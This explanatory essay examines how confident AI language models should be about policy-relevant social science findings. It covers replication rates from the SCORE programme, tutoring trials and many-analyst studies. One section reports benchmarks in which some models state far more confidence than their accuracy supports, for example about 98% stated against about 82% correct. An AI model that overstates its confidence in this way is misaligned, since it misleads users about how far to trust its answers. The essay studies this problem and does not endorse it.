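# How confident AI models should be about social science findings that bear on policy

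## What it means for a model to be calibrated about a social science finding

People now ask AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what research has found about public policy, such as whether minimum wages cost jobs, whether a policing method cuts crime, or whether a school programme raises grades. Every answer conveys some degree of confidence, whether it gives a percentage, says "probably", or does neither. That confidence can be wrong even when the answer is right. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated when its confidence matches its record, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance turn out to hold. Calibration is hard in social science because publication is a weak guide to whether a finding will hold. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 164 papers again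 on new data, and about half held up.

### One question, three claims

Suppose a school official asks a model whether tutoring raises test scores. "Yes" looks like a safe answer, but it could mean any of these:

- The result would recur. If researchers ran the same study on new pupils, they would again find higher scores among the tutored.
- The average effect is real. Tutoring caused the gain among the kind of pupils in the study, and the gain does not come from how the researchers picked or measured them.
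- The policy would have this effect where the user lives. A scheme in the official's own district, with its own tutors, timetable and budget, would raise scores by about as much.

A model should usually be most confident that a result will recur, less confident that it reflects a real effect, and least confident that the effect will carry over to other schools. A biased comparison can recur as reliably as a sound one, and a real effect in one set of schools may not appear in another. This order doesn't always hold, because a real but small effect can easily fail to recur if the repeat study has too few pupils to detect it.

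### How researchers measure an effect

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the programme. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial in the 2023-24 school year, which used a lottery to assign about 17,000 American pupils at eight sites either to tutoring or to whatever their schools normally offered. Because only the lottery determined which group each pupil was in, a gap in later scores that is too big to be explained by chance must come from the tutoring.

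Researchers often can't use a lottery to decide who gets a programme, so they turn to a quasi-experiment, in which they find an existing comparison group and try to make it resemble the treated one. Moore, Morton and colleagues (2024) did this for England's national tutoring scheme in *National Tutoring Programme Year 3 Impact Report*. Their main problem was selection bias. Schools tended to choose the pupils who had fallen furthest behind, who would have scored below their classmates anyway. Moore and colleagues tried to correct for this by looking only at pupils whom schools had already picked for tutoring the year before, but they still found strong signs of bias. They expect the true effect to be larger than their estimate. Repeating the analysis on the next year's pupils would probably reproduce the bias, so getting the same result again would not show that the estimate was right.

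Tests use different scales, so researchers convert gains into an effect size, often in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that taking part in tutoring raises scores by 0.06 to 0.09 SD, which they equate with one to two months of extra learning. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* expresses effect sizes as probabilities instead. At 0.06 SD, a randomly chosen treated pupil outscores a randomly chosen control pupil 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

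Any estimate from a sample has a margin of error. Researchers usually give it as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For New Mexico, one of the eight sites, the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.25 SD, or from almost no gain to a large one.

Statistical significance is a cruder summary of the same uncertainty. By convention, researchers call a result significant when a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. Significance does not measure importance, and its absence does not show that there was no effect. *Action Tutoring Year 6 Mathematics Programme Quasi-Experimental Impact Evaluation*, from England's National Foundation for Educational Research, compared 61 schools that used a tutoring programme with 305 similar schools that did not. Poorer pupils in the tutoring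 schools scored one point higher in maths, equivalent to about two months' progress. The gain was not statistically significant because so few schools took part, and a model would be wrong to report it as "tutoring had no effect".

That evaluation lacked statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In *Beyond the Classroom* (2025), a randomised trial with 333 pupils, the average effect on literacy was not significant either, but that rules out little. By a rough calculation, a trial that splits 333 pupils evenly and compares only their final scores will detect a true effect of 0.42 SD about 97% of the time, but a true effect of 0.16 SD only about 31% of the time. (Adjusting for earlier scores raises both figures.) Large trials can also be inconclusive. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and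 Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 large school trials with 1.2 million pupils in total and found a mean effect of 0.06 SD, with confidence intervals that were on average 0.30 SD wide. An interval of that width centred on 0.06 runs from -0.09 to 0.21, so it is consistent with mild harm, no effect, or a gain that many districts would pay for.

The usual remedy is meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD, close to a year of reading progress for a child in the later years of primary school.

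### From the average to the user's district

Kraft and colleagues think the official should not expect 0.42 SD. Well over half of the trials tested programmes for fewer than 100 pupils, and these had an average effect of 0.55 SD. Among American programmes with at least 1,000 pupils, the average effect on standardised tests was 0.16 SD. Even that figure is uncertain, because only nine trials in the whole collection were that large.

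The distinction here is between internal validity (whether a study gets the effect right for the people in it) and external validity (whether the effect carries over to others). Randomisation secures the first and does little for the second. The large schemes that followed the pandemic bear this out:

- Across the eight American sites of Bhatt and colleagues, the estimates for the more intensive form of tutoring ranged from 0.008 to 0.13 SD. A year earlier UChicago Education Lab (2024), reporting on the same project in Chicago and in Fulton County, Georgia, had put the gain in maths at about two-thirds of a year of learning.
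- In England, Moore and colleagues found gains of a month's progress or less at the end of primary school, and smaller ones at 16.
- Kraft and colleagues cite an audit in the Australian state of Victoria that found no significant effect, and their own study of Nashville, where reading improved by 0.09 SD and maths not at all.

An official in any of these places could have read the same 0.42 figure. A model might reasonably be 95% sure that another batch of small tutoring trials would show a gain on average, but at most 50% sure that a particular large district would gain more than 0.1 SD.

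### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers have several ways to check a finding, and they have been careless about the names. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) concedes that the Center, an American nonprofit, had itself used "reproducibility" for projects that collected new data. It now separates three checks:

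- Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether the reported result comes out.
- Robustness concerns other reasonable analyses of the same data. Kraft and colleagues tested their own average this way: without the most extreme 2.5% of estimates at each end, it dropped from 0.42 to 0.38 SD.
- Replication tests the same claim on data that the original study did not use.

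A finding can pass one check and fail another. Rerunning the original code will reproduce a result even if it was a fluke, so a successful reproduction is little evidence that the result would hold for new pupils. Replication is direct evidence of whether a result would recur. Robustness is more relevant to whether the average effect is real, since a gain that appears under only one of several sensible analyses deserves little trust. A replication in a similar district is about the best evidence available for the official's own district, but few findings have one.

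### Scoring a forecaster

No single claim can reveal whether a forecaster is calibrated. It takes a batch, and a way to score it. The commonest is the Brier score: take the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim held, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the claims. Lower is better. Take ten published claims, of which five hold up:

| Forecast | Gaps | Brier score | Calibrated? |
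|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every claim | five of 0.1, five of 0.9 | 0.41 | No |
| 0.5 for every claim | ten of 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.8 for five claims (four hold), 0.2 for the other five (one holds) | eight of 0.2, two of 0.8 | 0.16 | Yes |

A forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help an official choose among ten programmes. The official needs someone who can sort likely claims from unlikely ones, an ability statisticians call resolution. Calibration and resolution affect the score separately. When half of the claims hold, the score starts at 0.25. Saying 0.9 every time is 0.4 away from the true rate of 0.5, so poor calibration adds the square of 0.4, or 0.16, and raises the score to 0.41. Sorting the claims lowers the score instead. The share that held in each group is 0.3 away from the overall half, so resolution subtracts the square of 0.3, or 0.09,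 and brings the score down from 0.25 to 0.16.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating what it believes. Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because the baseline score depends on the share of claims that hold. For example, someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% confidence in each guess will score 0.1875 on average.

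ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 such questions to 15 models, and five of the models did worse than that honest guesser, some of them in spite of reasonable accuracy. Knowing a lot is evidently not enough. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 somewhat older models gave their answers 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The excess was worst on hard questions; on easy ones the models tended to be too modest.

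A model can also have resolution without calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average forecast was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, for a Brier score of 0.351. A forecast of 0.103 for every problem would have scored about 0.09. But the model tended to give higher odds to the problems it went on to solve. This overconfidence is easier to correct than a lack of resolution, because anyone who knows the model's track record can lower its forecasts, while identical forecasts contain no ranking to recover. None of these tests used social science findings, so they show that the faults exist but not how large they are on policy questions.

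### A spread over effect sizes

Marking each claim as held or failed keeps the arithmetic simple but ignores the size of the effect. Being 80% sure that "tutoring works" is of little use, because gains of 0.02 SD and 0.4 SD both count as working. The programmes that Bhatt and colleagues studied cost roughly $1,200 to $2,000 per pupil, so the official needs to know how likely the gain is to be big enough to justify the money.

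It is better, then, for a model to hold a probability distribution over possible effect sizes, because it can use the distribution to answer any yes-or-no question about the size of the effect, and it could not recover the distribution from a bare "yes". Kraft and colleagues report a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of one further programme would probably fall, of -0.31 to 1.16 SD. If effects follow a bell curve, that implies about an 87% chance that a given programme helps, a 72% chance that it adds more than 0.2 SD, and a 13% chance that it does harm. For a large district, the whole distribution should shift down, towards an average of 0.16 SD or lower.

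A prediction interval also accounts for heterogeneity, the real variation between places and groups, which a confidence interval for the average leaves out. More trials will make the estimate of the average more precise, but Nashville and Chicago will still differ. A model that quotes only the narrow interval around the average will sound far too sure about any one district.

### Internal probability, stated number, wording

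A model's confidence can mean three different things. The first is its internal probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers with access to the model can read off the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". The second is the number, such as 80%, that the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. This number is also generated text and may not match the internal probability. The third is the confidence conveyed by wording such as "probably", "some evidence suggests" or "research shows", which is all most users see.

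*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares token probabilities, stated percentages and hedging words as measures of confidence in 23 variants of small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched actual accuracy best, followed by hedging words. Stated percentages, which clustered on multiples of five, were worst. But when the models answered in their own words, as they would on a policy question, token probabilities reflected fluency more than correctness, and hedging words did slightly better.

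Some stronger models still state unreliable confidence levels. In the tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more, its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the testers buried the evidence.

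Readers also have to guess how much confidence a model's wording conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence each hedge conveyed. For English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide, and there was real disagreement between readers as well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that models' own confidence predicted the accuracy of their answers much better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations, mostly because people trusted the answers too much. Models make this worse by hedging rarely and inconsistently, a pattern that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. So a model's estimate for the official's district could have a sensible spread, but if the model writes "research shows that tutoring raises test scores",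 the official could still expect 0.42.

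## The SCORE replications of published findings

A model needs a starting estimate of how often findings of a given kind hold up before it weighs the details of a particular study. The largest source of such estimates for social science is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The New York Times (2026) traces the idea to Adam Russell, then a DARPA programme manager, who wanted something like a credit score for science so that officials would know which findings could support a policy. Russell hoped that AI systems would produce the scores. Testing those systems required a large set of findings with known outcomes, which 865 researchers helped to assemble. The Center for Open Science coordinated the sampling, the reproductions and the replications, and the Metascience Lab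 at Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary ran the robustness tests (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

### From 3,900 papers to 164

The organisers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 well-regarded journals, spreading the draw across journals and the years 2009 to 2018. For most papers, a trained coder picked one statistically significant result that supported a claim in the abstract. Of these papers, 1,500 became candidates for replication, and their mix of fields matched that of the full sample.

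From that point on, selection was no longer random, because a paper was replicated only if a team with suitable skills, time and money came forward. Teams started replications of 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the candidate papers but 35% of those with finished replications, while education fell from 11% to 8%. Expensive studies are probably under-represented, and nobody knows whether they replicate better or worse than cheap ones.

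The replications were careful. Each team sent its plan to independent reviewers, including an author of the original study if one was willing. The team then registered the plan before starting, so that it couldn't change the analysis after seeing the results without anyone noticing. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used.

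### How many findings replicated

Tyner and colleagues' main criterion for a successful replication is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed many claims, so they also weighted the results so that each paper counted once. If two of a paper's three claims replicated, for example, it counted as two-thirds of a success. With this weighting, 80.8 of the 164 papers replicated, or 49.3%, with a confidence interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The figure by paper is the better base rate for someone reading a new paper, because a few papers with many claims can't dominate it.

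Effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted as many results as they could to a correlation, r, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that is like the difference between their means falling from about 0.52 SD to 0.20 SD. About 80% of papers had a smaller effect in the replication than in the original study.

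Some shrinkage is inevitable when researchers select results for being significant. The median original study had a sample of 206, and in a sample that size a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant study of that size overstates it. But the median would also fall if some of the true effects were zero, so we can't tell from the two medians how much a typical real effect was overstated.

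SCORE tested only positive results, and this selection contributed to the decline, but only slightly. From a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of all the claims were significant, so choosing only significant ones excluded about a tenth. Most of the selection had already happened when authors and journals decided what to publish. The 49% still applies only to positive results. A paper reporting that a programme had no effect needs a different base rate, which can't be estimated from SCORE.

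### Thirteen definitions of success

Statistical significance is a crude test of whether two studies agree. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other measures, and the success rates ran from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Six of the 13 show where the spread comes from:

| What counts as success | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Original and replication, pooled, give a significant effect in the original direction | 75% |
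| The replication does not rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% |
| The replication's estimate falls in the range expected given the uncertainty of both studies | 51% |
| The replication is significant and shows the original pattern | 49% |
| The replication's estimate falls inside the original's confidence interval | 39% |
| The original estimate falls inside the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

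Pooling the original result with the replication gives the highest figure because the original was selected for being significant. The measures with the lowest figures have strict criteria for effect size, so a replication can fail them by finding an effect that is too large. The 13 measures include the teams' own verdicts, but these add little information because they almost always followed statistical significance.

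The right replication rate depends on what the user has asked, so a model that uses the same rate for every question will mislead some users. For an official who wants to know whether a programme does any good, the direction of the effect matters, and 49% is a reasonable starting point. An official who has budgeted for the published gain needs the effect to be about as large as reported, and the rates for that are nearer 30% or 40%.

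### Economics, education and sociology

Minimum wages, policing and school programmes fall under three of SCORE's six fields:

| Field | Papers replicated | Rate | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (with finance) | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Sociology (with criminology) | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

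The other three fields (business, political science and psychology) had rates between 47% and 52%. The samples are far too small to show that a model should trust education research more than economics. If two more education papers had failed to replicate, the field's rate would have been 48%, just below psychology's. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, gives confidence intervals of 32% to 86% for education and 28% to 64% for economics. Each interval contains the other field's estimate. Differences as large as those among the six fields would often arise by chance even if every field had the same true rate (P = 0.76).

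The comparison is also uneven because most of the education and sociology replications used existing data, while most of those in psychology and business collected new data. The order of the fields changes with the kind of check. Abatayo and colleagues found that education had the lowest rate of reproduction, at 25%, and economics nearly the highest, at 70%. There is even less evidence for criminology, which makes up only part of the 18 sociology papers. A model would do better to start from about 50% in every field than to use 42% for a wage study and 63% for a school study.

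### How many of the claims are real?

A replication rate of 49% does not mean that 49% of the claims are true. Some real effects fail to replicate because the new study misses them, and some false claims pass by luck. Suppose that a replication detects a real effect 90% of the time. A false claim, meaning one where the true effect is zero, has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, but half of those results point the wrong way, so it passes 2.5% of the time. If *p* is the share of claims that are real, then

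0.9*p* + 0.025(1 − *p*) = 0.49

which gives *p* = 0.465 / 0.875, or about 53%.

The 90% figure is the weak point in this estimate. Tyner and colleagues report a median power of 99.6%, but that is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and most effects turned out smaller. The median replication had a sample of 545. By a standard approximation, a study that size will almost always detect a correlation of 0.25 but will detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. If real effects were typically that small, about 74% of the claims would be real, and many of the failed replications would have been testing real effects that the original studies overestimated.

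The replications that found a significant effect in the opposite direction push the estimate the other way. If 47% of the claims were false and each had a 2.5% chance of a significant reversal, about two papers out of 164 should have reversed. Even if every claim were false, the expected number would be about four, but 16 reversed. Chance can't plausibly account for that, so the division into real effects and zero effects must be wrong. Some of the relationships probably do run the other way, at least in the new data. Other comparisons may be biased and yield a significant difference whether or not the supposed cause has any effect.

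Whatever produced the reversals could also have produced false successes. If it pushed results in the claimed direction as often as against it, almost 10 percentage points of the 49% would be successes that happened for reasons unrelated to the original claim. A false claim would replicate about 17% of the time, and the estimated share of true claims would fall to 44%.

| Chance of detecting a real effect | Chance that a false claim passes | Share of claims that are real |
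|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 2.5% | 48% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 53% |
| 65% | 2.5% | 74% |
| 90% | 17% | 44% |

The same replication rate could therefore mean that anywhere from under half to about three-quarters of the claims are real. A model can be fairly sure that a new positive finding has about an even chance of replicating, but it should be much less sure how likely the claim is to be true.

Defenders of the original studies often reply that the replication was not the same study. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it a decade later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus mattered. Reviewing the plans in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and some of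 the failures, including some of the reversals, may reflect real differences between settings. That is a good reason not to call the original authors wrong, but it shouldn't make a model more confident when it advises an official, because the official's district will also differ from the original setting, probably by more than a replication designed to match it.

### The same data, analysed again

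Some findings may fail on new data because the original analysis was flawed. SCORE checked this in two ways. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to rerun the analyses in 600 of the sampled papers. They couldn't for most of them, because only 144 papers had shared data and the team could assemble data from the original sources for only another 38. Over half of the political science papers had data available, compared with about 39% in economics and 3% in education.

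Miske and colleagues tested 143 papers and reproduced the results of 53.6% precisely. The figure rises to 73.5% with approximate matches, defined as effects within 15% of the published ones and P values within 0.05. The team at least approximately reproduced 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, but 38% of those for which it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A failure after rebuilding the dataset may only mean that the paper described its methods badly. If every paper that could not be tested counts as a failure, only 17.5% of the 600 papers pass, but that figure measures how much readers can verify, not how often authors report their results wrongly.

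Robustness is a harder test because it allows the analysis to change. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts, who each tested it in the way they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes matched the original much less often. Only 34% of the estimates came within 0.05 SD of the original, and 57% came within 0.20 SD, which is larger than the effect of many school programmes.

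All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80. So a typical published claim has majority support among people who reanalyse its data, but usually at least one competent analyst would not have reported it. Studies with large samples did no better. Reanalyses reached the original conclusion 82% of the time for experiments and 69% of the time for observational studies, in which researchers analyse events they did not control. Evidence on policy questions is usually observational, because governments rarely assign minimum wages or sentencing laws at random.

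These rates could be too high or too low. Aczel and colleagues could only use studies whose data they could obtain and whose results they had reproduced, which probably favours sound work. But analysts may have enjoyed finding something new, and some of their analyses may have been worse than the originals. The reanalyses also gave smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 SD against 0.43 SD in the original studies. Both used the same data, so differences between samples can't explain the drop. Either the original authors leaned towards analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts leaned towards ones that gave smaller effects.

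Abatayo and colleagues compared reproduction, robustness and replication across the programme and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three pairs. The estimates are rough, and the correlation between reproduction and robustness is probably distorted, because passing the reproduction check helped a study qualify for robustness tests. Still, there is no sign of a general quality that all three checks measure. Rerunning a study's code takes less work than replicating the study, but a model should not treat it as a substitute, and a successful reproduction should raise the model's forecast that a finding will replicate only a little.

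### Have things improved since 2018?

All the papers in SCORE are at least eight years old, and social scientists have changed how they work since then. Miske and colleagues found that 27% of the 62 journals required authors to share data in 2018, and 52% did by the middle of 2025. The share of journals that checked results before publication rose from 3% to 19%. If these reforms work, 49% is too low for a new paper.

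The best evidence on recent work comes from a separate project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), which examined 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that required authors to share data and code. Small teams reran each analysis and then varied it, for example by adding control variables or dropping outliers. They reproduced 85% of the published results. Of the originally significant estimates, 72% remained significant in the same direction when the teams changed the analysis, and 87% did when they used new data, such as a later wave of the same survey.

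The 87% and 49% figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Brodeur and colleagues counted 370 separate reanalyses, nearly all in economics, and a single article could supply many. Teams chose most of the articles themselves, and could add data only where a comparable source existed. Running much the same code on a new wave of the same survey is also an easier test than a new study that another team has designed.

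The other results give less support to the reforms. The 85% reproduction rate is not clearly better than the rate for SCORE's older papers with shared data and code, which was 91% for at least approximate reproduction and 77% for precise reproduction. Authors now share their materials much more often, but those who share may be no more accurate than before. The robustness rate of 72% is also close to the 74% that Aczel and colleagues found, although the two projects measured it differently. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles. The teams could still reproduce some of these articles, because faulty code gives the same wrong answer every time. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the average team probably missed some problems.

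Brodeur and colleagues also found strong evidence of publication bias in these recent articles. An unusual number of the published results were just past the threshold for statistical significance, and this bunching disappeared in the reanalyses. One would expect this pattern if authors or journals still prefer results that barely reach significance.

SCORE found no significant trend within the decade it covered either (P = 0.14), though most of the stricter journal rules came later. A model could reasonably put the chance of replication somewhat above 50% for a recent economics paper with open data and code. How far above is a guess, since Brodeur and colleagues did not measure a general replication rate for recent papers.

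### Using the base rate for one new paper

Suppose a model knows only that a new paper in a well-regarded journal reports that a school programme raised grades by 0.5 SD. Based on SCORE's results, the model could forecast that a well-run replication has about a 50% chance of finding a significant gain, a 40% chance of finding no clear effect, and a 10% chance of finding a significant loss. 0.2 SD is a better first guess at the size of the effect than 0.5 SD. This forecast is more useful and much less confident than the statement that "a study found that the programme raises grades".

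But a model that relied only on the base rate would give every paper the same probability of replicating. To do better, it has to use details of the study, such as the sample size, the design, and how narrowly the result passed the significance threshold. Such information evidently helps, since the experts who made forecasts for SCORE were right about three-quarters of the time. If someone has already repeated the study, the result of that replication should count for far more than the base rate.

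The base rate is also less useful for claims that rest on more than one paper. Twenty studies that agree justify more confidence than one. They would justify near-certainty if they were independent, but the same preference for significant results may have shaped them all.

A replication rate also can't show whether a finding has been interpreted correctly, because a bias like the one in the English tutoring data can recur in every new study.

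## Many analysts on one dataset about immigration and social policy

When five analysts test the same claim on the same data, as in the robustness tests of 100 published studies, they often disagree. Five results are too few to show how widely analysts can disagree or why. Some researchers therefore run a many-analysts study, in which dozens of independent teams answer one question with the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) used this method to study whether immigration lowers public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a long-standing question in politics and sociology.

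### What 73 teams found

The 73 teams, 161 researchers in total, received data from a long-running international survey. It covers 31 mostly rich countries in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, and includes six questions about what the government should provide, such as jobs, health care and housing. The teams also received two measures of immigration, the stock (immigrants as a share of the population) and the flow (the yearly net change). Each team first reproduced part of a published study that had found no effect, then designed its own test and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so they had little reason to hunt for a striking result.

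Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 usable estimates. More than half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed significantly lower support where immigration was higher, and 17% showed significantly higher support. The teams also gave verdicts on the hypothesis, and some gave a separate one for each measure of immigration. In the 89 verdicts, teams rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times, and concluded 12 times that the data could not test it.

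A model could use these counts to forecast that another competent team analysing the same data would have about a 26% chance of supporting the hypothesis. It should not treat that figure as the probability that immigration lowers support for social policy, because the teams may share a mistake, and starting from a study that found no effect may have biased them towards finding none.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the teams' results differed. They catalogued 166 features of the analyses and the teams, 107 of which were common enough to study. The recorded choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. The verdicts were nearly as hard to explain. Even the share of a team's own results that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in verdicts,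 so teams with similar numbers often drew different conclusions from them.

Breznau and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to hundreds of decisions so small that researchers don't notice making them. A simpler explanation for some of it may be that the same choice raises the estimate alongside some choices and lowers it alongside others, and so explains little on its own. Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of choices, but 71 teams are too few to test larger combinations.

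Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since two measures of immigration and six policy questions make 12 pairs. A sudden inflow might turn voters against housing aid without changing their views on pensions, and two teams that each reported one of these results would not disagree. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate the usual situation, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for it, rather than find the best possible test. Engzell is right that the spread overstates the uncertainty about any one precise question. But a user who asks an AI model whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state is also asking an imprecise question.

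### Did the researchers' own views matter?

Before analyzing the data, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these views and the researchers' results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the same estimates in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found a significant link.

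They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. The estimates measure how many SD policy support changes when immigration rises by one SD, and most were small, with the middle 80% spanning only about 0.12. After adjusting for discipline, skills, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 0.085 higher than those of anti-immigration teams. The standard error was 0.031. (A standard error measures the sampling uncertainty of an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side.)

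Breznau and colleagues had missed this gap, according to Borjas and Breznau, because they looked for an effect of views while holding the design of the analysis constant. If researchers' views affect results by way of the design, that method hides the effect. Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
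- whether to model variation between countries and years as a separate level
- whether to use every available country
- whether to include the 2016 wave.

They calculated the average estimate for each of the 58 combinations that teams had used. Pro-immigration teams chose combinations that averaged 0.058 higher than those of anti-immigration teams, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. The true share is probably lower, because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages. Those averages come entirely from the same teams' own results, so some of the match is automatic.

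Other participants had also scored each design without seeing its results. Moderate teams had the highest average score (0.35), followed by anti-immigration teams (0.03) and pro-immigration teams (−0.33). This could mean that strong views lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau point out that reviewers may just have favoured conventional designs.

The evidence for the gap is thin. It is only 0.033 without adjustments and grows to 0.085 mainly because Borjas and Breznau adjust for the researchers' disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but attribute them to a coding error. They say the error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that the gap is no longer significant once they correct it. The gap also disappears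 when they use the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper on the same data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment warrants a correction.

Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of their own analysis and found a link in 88% of them at a lenient threshold (P < 0.10). That doesn't settle the dispute, because all the versions may share the disputed coding. A model asked whether ideology biases research could fairly say that this experiment suggests it does. It should not give an effect size, since a result that depends on nine teams and 80 data points could easily change.

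### Taking the choices away one at a time

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested more directly which choices matter by removing them in stages. They recruited 146 teams to estimate how much DACA changed the probability that eligible people work full-time. DACA is an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work legally. Every team used the same national survey and did the task three times. In Task 1, they could design the study as they liked. In Task 2, the organisers specified the treated and comparison groups. In Task 3, the organisers also supplied a dataset they had already cleaned.

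| | Task 1: free choice | Task 2: groups specified | Task 3: clean data supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Width of the middle half | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Share of estimates that were significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Specifying the groups did not narrow the spread of results, but supplying clean data did. The same pattern appears when Huntington-Klein and Portner give more weight to precise estimates. The spread was then 3.1 points at first, 4.0 with the groups specified, and 2.4 with clean data supplied.

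The teams didn't reach agreement in Task 2, largely because most of them didn't build the groups as instructed. Only 20% to 25% matched the definition of the treated group in every detail. Some included people who had arrived at 16, although the definition required arrival before 16. A few selected people who had never served in the military instead of veterans, probably because they had misread a code in the data. The teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get higher estimates, closer to those in Task 3.

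The groups were supposed to be identical in Tasks 2 and 3, so the rise in the median from 3.2 to 5.0 points probably comes from errors and choices in preparing the data. If the organisers cleaned the data correctly, most teams' results in Task 2 were off in the same direction, and averaging them would not have removed the error.

The improvement in Task 3 was also limited to the middle of the distribution. A few extreme results kept the standard deviation across all teams at about 10 percentage points in every task, and formal tests found no significant fall in variance.

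Several likely explanations accounted for little of the spread. The teams used 333 different sets of control variables in 435 submissions, but these choices had little effect on the estimates. Neither the researchers' experience nor peer review made a clear difference. A team's result in Task 1 also barely predicted its result in Task 3 (the correlation was 0.016), so no teams had consistently high or low estimates that a reader could correct for. Papers usually describe their control variables in detail and their data cleaning briefly, so a model reading only the published text can't examine the data cleaning, which mattered most here.

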